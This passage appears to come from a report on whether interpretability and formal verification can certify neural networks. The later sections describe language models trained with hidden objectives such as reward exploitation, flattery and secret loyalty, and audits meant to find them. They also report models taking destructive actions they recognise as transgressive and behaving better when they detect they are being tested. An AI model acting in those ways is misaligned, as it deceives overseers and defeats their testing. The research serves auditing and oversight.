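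Understanding the network makes shorter proofs possible. Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the attention layer attends more to larger numbers, almost regardless of their order, and copies what it attends to. A number gets about 3.44 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. In the list 5, 9, 3, 8, 9 gets 77 per cent of the attention, 8 gets 22 per cent, and 5 and 3 together get less than 1 per cent.

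Since the layer computes a weighted average, the program only has to check lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. For 5, 9, 3, 8, these lists use only those numbers, with 9 as the largest and 8 in last place. If the network is right on all of them, it must also be right on 5, 9, 3, 8. This reduces the computation by a factor of about four million.

| Proof | Accuracy proved (%) | Operations | Unexplained dimensions |
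|---|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92 | 141 trillion | 1.07 billion |
| Check lists with at most three different numbers | 95.31 | 34 million | 16,384 |
| Avoid checking every set of three numbers | 70.2 | 2.1 million | 8,192 |
| The same, without the averaging step | 34.9 | 2.1 million | 8,192 |

The last column gives the number of free values still needed to describe the network's behaviour if the explanation is right. Shorter proofs tend to leave fewer free values, but they also prove less.

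The averaging step shows how an explanation can tighten a bound. Suppose we want the minimum of f(x, y) + g(y, z) without trying every combination of x, y and z. Let f be 5 when y is 1 and 0 when y is 2, and let g be 0 when y is 1 and 5 when y is 2. The sum is always 5, but minimising f and g separately gives a lower bound of 0. If we first subtract from g its average for each y and add that average to f, the separate minima are 5 and 0, which add up to the true minimum. This step helps when g varies much more with y than with z, and Gross and colleagues knew from their analysis where this was true.

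These bounds cover every possible input, which no collection of labelled features does. But a proved accuracy of 95.31 per cent allows almost 60 times as many errors as the networks actually make. The method also requires a known probability for every input and, like formal verification, an exact definition of the right answer.

### Why the proofs don't scale

The main obstacle is bounding the error from whatever the explanation leaves out. In these networks, one pattern in the attention weights was about 620 times as strong as the next, so ignoring the rest should cause little error. But the weights are a product of several matrices. When Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the small errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound on the total error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the proof useless.

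*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) applies the approach to networks that combine two reorderings of five objects into one. There are 120 reorderings and so 14,400 possible pairs. The paper's program ran three times as fast as trying every pair, and it proved an accuracy of at least 95 per cent for 45 per cent of the networks. Earlier researchers had proposed two explanations of such networks, and neither alone gave a useful bound. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a general test for such explanations, which may be the most practical use of these proofs at present. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) extends the approach to a processing block that adds numbers as on a clock face, and seeks bounds that require computation only in proportion to the number of weights.

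People had to write all these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to generate them from a crosscoder trained on every layer of one model. Let εₗ be the largest possible error after layer l, let K be the most by which a layer can stretch a difference, and let e be the new error at each layer. Then

εₗ = Kεₗ₋₁ + e.

If K is 2 and e is 0.01, the bound is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10 million after thirty. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't rely on this unless someone can show why they do.

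For a language model with 33 million weights, the resulting bounds were informative only within a single processing block. A change to the crosscoder's training made its features interact less. The strongest feature's share of the input to a neuron rose from 30 to 80 per cent, but reconstruction error also increased by about 20 per cent. The weaker interactions may help future proofs, but *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) notes that methods based on proof or formal verification still work only on small models.

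### Guarantees about the explanation itself

A less ambitious goal is to prove that an explanation stays accurate for all inputs close to a given one. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, studied SAEs and transcoders, which resemble SAEs but are trained to imitate a processing block. They first reworded sentences and compared the 20 most active features before and after. The overlap is the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, so two lists that share 10 features have an overlap of 0.33.

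Across five small language models, replacing one word with a synonym could reduce the average overlap to between 0.37 and 0.79, depending on the model and the type of explanation. Rewriting the whole sentence could reduce it to between 0.13 and 0.54. In one example, rewording a request about growing a pathogen changed its feature labels from biological culture to workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on those labels would have let the request through.

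Part of the instability comes from the models. Replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-word prediction in 21 per cent of cases, so a faithful explanation should sometimes change too. Ladner and Althoff therefore also used formal verification to bound the largest difference between the explanation and the model over a region of activations, a worst-case figure that an average reconstruction error can't provide. For GPT-2, the differences grew in later layers, arguably too much for a meaningful interpretation.

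Ladner and Althoff lowered the proved bound by about 90 per cent by retraining a sparse autoencoder (SAE) to make it easier to verify. Even then, only two or three of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest. They also had to build the region for each layer from sampled activations, because verifiers can't yet propagate a set of inputs through the whole model.

Other work narrows the claim further. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves statements about attention near one input, for example that the same few words keep receiving the most attention. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses a solver to check small circuits against a written program. It builds circuits suitable for checking, after attempts to discover such circuits in trained models failed. This approach resembles Rudin's advice to choose a readable model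 from the start.

### Looking for planted flaws

Even if nobody can prove that a large model is safe, we can measure how often experts find a flaw that someone has deliberately put there. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to exploit errors in the system that scored its answers, then asked four teams to find the objective. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, failed. Because the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, the result doesn't show how much access to the internals contributed.

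In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) compared tools more systematically. They trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery and secret loyalty to a country. Each version learned its behaviour from either example conversations or documents describing it, then received one of two kinds of further training that discouraged it from admitting the behaviour.

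The auditor was another language model that could always chat with the model under investigation and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. It then made ten guesses, and the audit succeeded if any was right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits for each model and tool.

| Extra tool | What the tool uses | Audits that succeeded (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Outputs | 35.5 |
| Varied prompts for completing raw text | Outputs | 58.0 |
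| Varied prompts for writing the user's next message | Outputs | 53.2 |
| Varied openings that the model must continue | Outputs | 51.6 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Outputs | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | Internals | 22.3 |

The three best tools all used a second model to generate many different prompts. Tools that read or changed the model's internals raised the average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on models trained on documents and given the milder training against disclosure. They made almost no difference on models trained on conversations and given the same training against disclosure. SAEs provided little benefit on any type of model.

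The internals may still have contained useful evidence. Some tools produced informative results that the auditor ignored, couldn't separate from noise or failed to turn into a good guess. A more capable auditor might have done better. But a certification authority would also depend on its auditors' skill, so the success of the whole investigation matters more than the quality of a tool's output.

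The numbers also show why a clean audit is weak evidence of safety. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has a dangerous hidden behaviour, and an audit would find it 58 per cent of the time and never raise a false alarm. After a clean audit, the chance is

0.1 × 0.42 / (0.1 × 0.42 + 0.9) = 0.045,

or 4.5 per cent. This also assumes that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones. An audit that found 99 per cent of flaws would reduce the chance to 0.1 per cent, but nobody has shown that any present method is that reliable.

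### What developers conclude from internal evidence

Developers of large language models already use some of these methods when deciding whether to release a model. They publish the results in system cards, which serve some of the purposes of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

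Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, and that interpretability analyses indicate the model is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. If so, the actions are not simple misunderstandings. Knowing this could help engineers choose a remedy, but it doesn't establish an upper limit on how often such actions will happen.

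Internal evidence can also cast doubt on the tests. In Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.7, fewer than 1 per cent of baseline transcripts mentioned that the model was being evaluated. But when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being evaluated, deceptive behaviour increased more than it had in earlier models, according to All Things How, a technology website. The model may therefore behave well in tests partly because it recognises them as tests. Anthropic had not fully resolved this question when it released the model.

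Anthropic's overall judgements of risk have rested at least partly on other grounds. Its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (2026) argued from a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already judged to pose very low alignment risk. Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Fable 5 and showed no new worrying alignment properties. In the later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from "very low" to "low" because it was less certain after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations.

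Testing can also miss failures that emerge in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reported that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks had revealed failures that the company's existing evaluations did not cover. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added monitoring of whole sequences of actions before restoring limited access. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported that in August 2026 the company was holding back its largest planned training run to gather "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". OpenAI made these decisions about its own models; an independent assessor did not make them.

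### Several explanations for one network

Another difficulty is that more than one explanation can pass every test. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. We can describe XOR as "A or B, but not both", or as "A without B, or B without A". Both descriptions give the right answer for all four input combinations but use different intermediate steps.

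Méloux and colleagues looked for circuits that could compute XOR without the rest of the network. They found 85, with an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. They also started with two possible algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps. Changing the matched neurons had to affect the output exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

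The median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but only up to about four tasks. Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may differ from these toy networks, but they argue that anyone who expects the multiple interpretations to disappear should show why.

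One reply is that an explanation needs only to predict and control behaviour, so it doesn't matter if others work equally well. For certification, I think this holds only if the explanation comes with a proof. The programs of Gross and colleagues and of Wu and colleagues give valid bounds even if the explanation behind them is wrong, though a bad explanation makes the bounds weaker. Without a proof, two explanations that agree on every test could make different predictions about an untested input, and an assessor would have no basis for choosing between them.

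A separate problem is that safety guarantees based on incomplete understanding may fail unexpectedly, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. They also consider it unclear whether present methods can deal with the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

### How reliable interpretation could become

Researchers disagree about how far future methods will overcome these limits. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared the long-term aim to a brain scan that would reveal a model's problems. He set a goal that the company's methods would reliably detect most model problems by 2027. As a sign of progress, he cited an exercise in which several teams found a deliberately introduced flaw, some with the help of interpretability tools.

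Neel Nanda was more cautious the same year in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, arguing that neither interpretability nor any other current approach is likely to show with high reliability that an advanced model is safe. One reason is that failing to find deception in a model doesn't show that there is none. He still supports the research, because imperfect methods with different weaknesses can catch more problems together than any one alone.

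Amodei and Nanda disagree less than their titles suggest. A method could reliably detect most problems, as Amodei hopes, and still miss a rare one that matters for a certificate. The *AuditBench* results support Nanda's caution about present tools, but they provide little evidence about what better tools could achieve. His case for combining methods depends on those methods missing different problems, which researchers would have to test.

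### Checking a retrained network

Comparing networks might help with the more limited task of checking whether a network that an authority has approved still works the same way after the manufacturer retrains it on new data. Repeating the whole assessment for the retrained network would be expensive.

Engineers could use centered kernel alignment (CKA) to compare two networks layer by layer on a fixed set of inputs. A difference larger than a new random seed usually produces would be a good reason to investigate. A small difference would not justify skipping tests, because CKA can stay close to 1, its maximum, even when a layer no longer distinguishes some inputs.

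A comparison of named concepts would be easier to interpret. In *Revealing Similar Semantics Inside CNNs* (2023), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues found directions for chosen concepts in three object detectors and compared how these directions responded to test images. Similar concepts appeared in all three networks, at similar relative depths. Comparing a network before and after retraining in this way could show, for example, that its representation of pedestrians had changed, but it would miss changes in any concept that had not been chosen for the comparison.

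Formal verification could provide a stronger check by bounding the difference between the old and new outputs. Suppose the approved network computes 3x and the retrained one 3.1x, for x between −1 and 1. Separate bounds on their outputs, ±3 and ±3.1, show only that they differ by at most 6.1. If a verifier runs both on the same x and subtracts the outputs, the difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1 in magnitude. Ladner and Althoff use this construction to compare a processing block with its transcoder. It would also work for two versions of a network, with the same limits on size.

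### Choosing redundant networks

Engineers may also want to know whether two networks are different enough to back each other up. If each fails on a share p of inputs and their failures have a correlation of r, the share on which both fail is

p² + r·p(1 − p).

If p is 1 in 10,000 and failures are uncorrelated, both fail on 1 input in 100 million. A correlation of only 0.01 raises this to about 1 in a million. Redundancy at low failure rates therefore depends on almost complete independence.

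Similarity scores are a poor way to establish that two networks won't fail on the same inputs. They summarise how the networks represent a whole set of inputs, but joint failures may occur on a few rare ones. Dissimilar layers don't guarantee different mistakes either, as Morcos and colleagues showed with networks trained on random labels. The findings of Mikriukov and colleagues also suggest that choosing different architectures may not produce networks with different concepts.

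Dissimilarity may still be a reasonable way to pick candidates for a redundant pair, because He and colleagues found that averaging networks gave larger gains when training had moved them in more different directions. But those gains were in average accuracy, so engineers would still have to measure the rate of joint failures directly.
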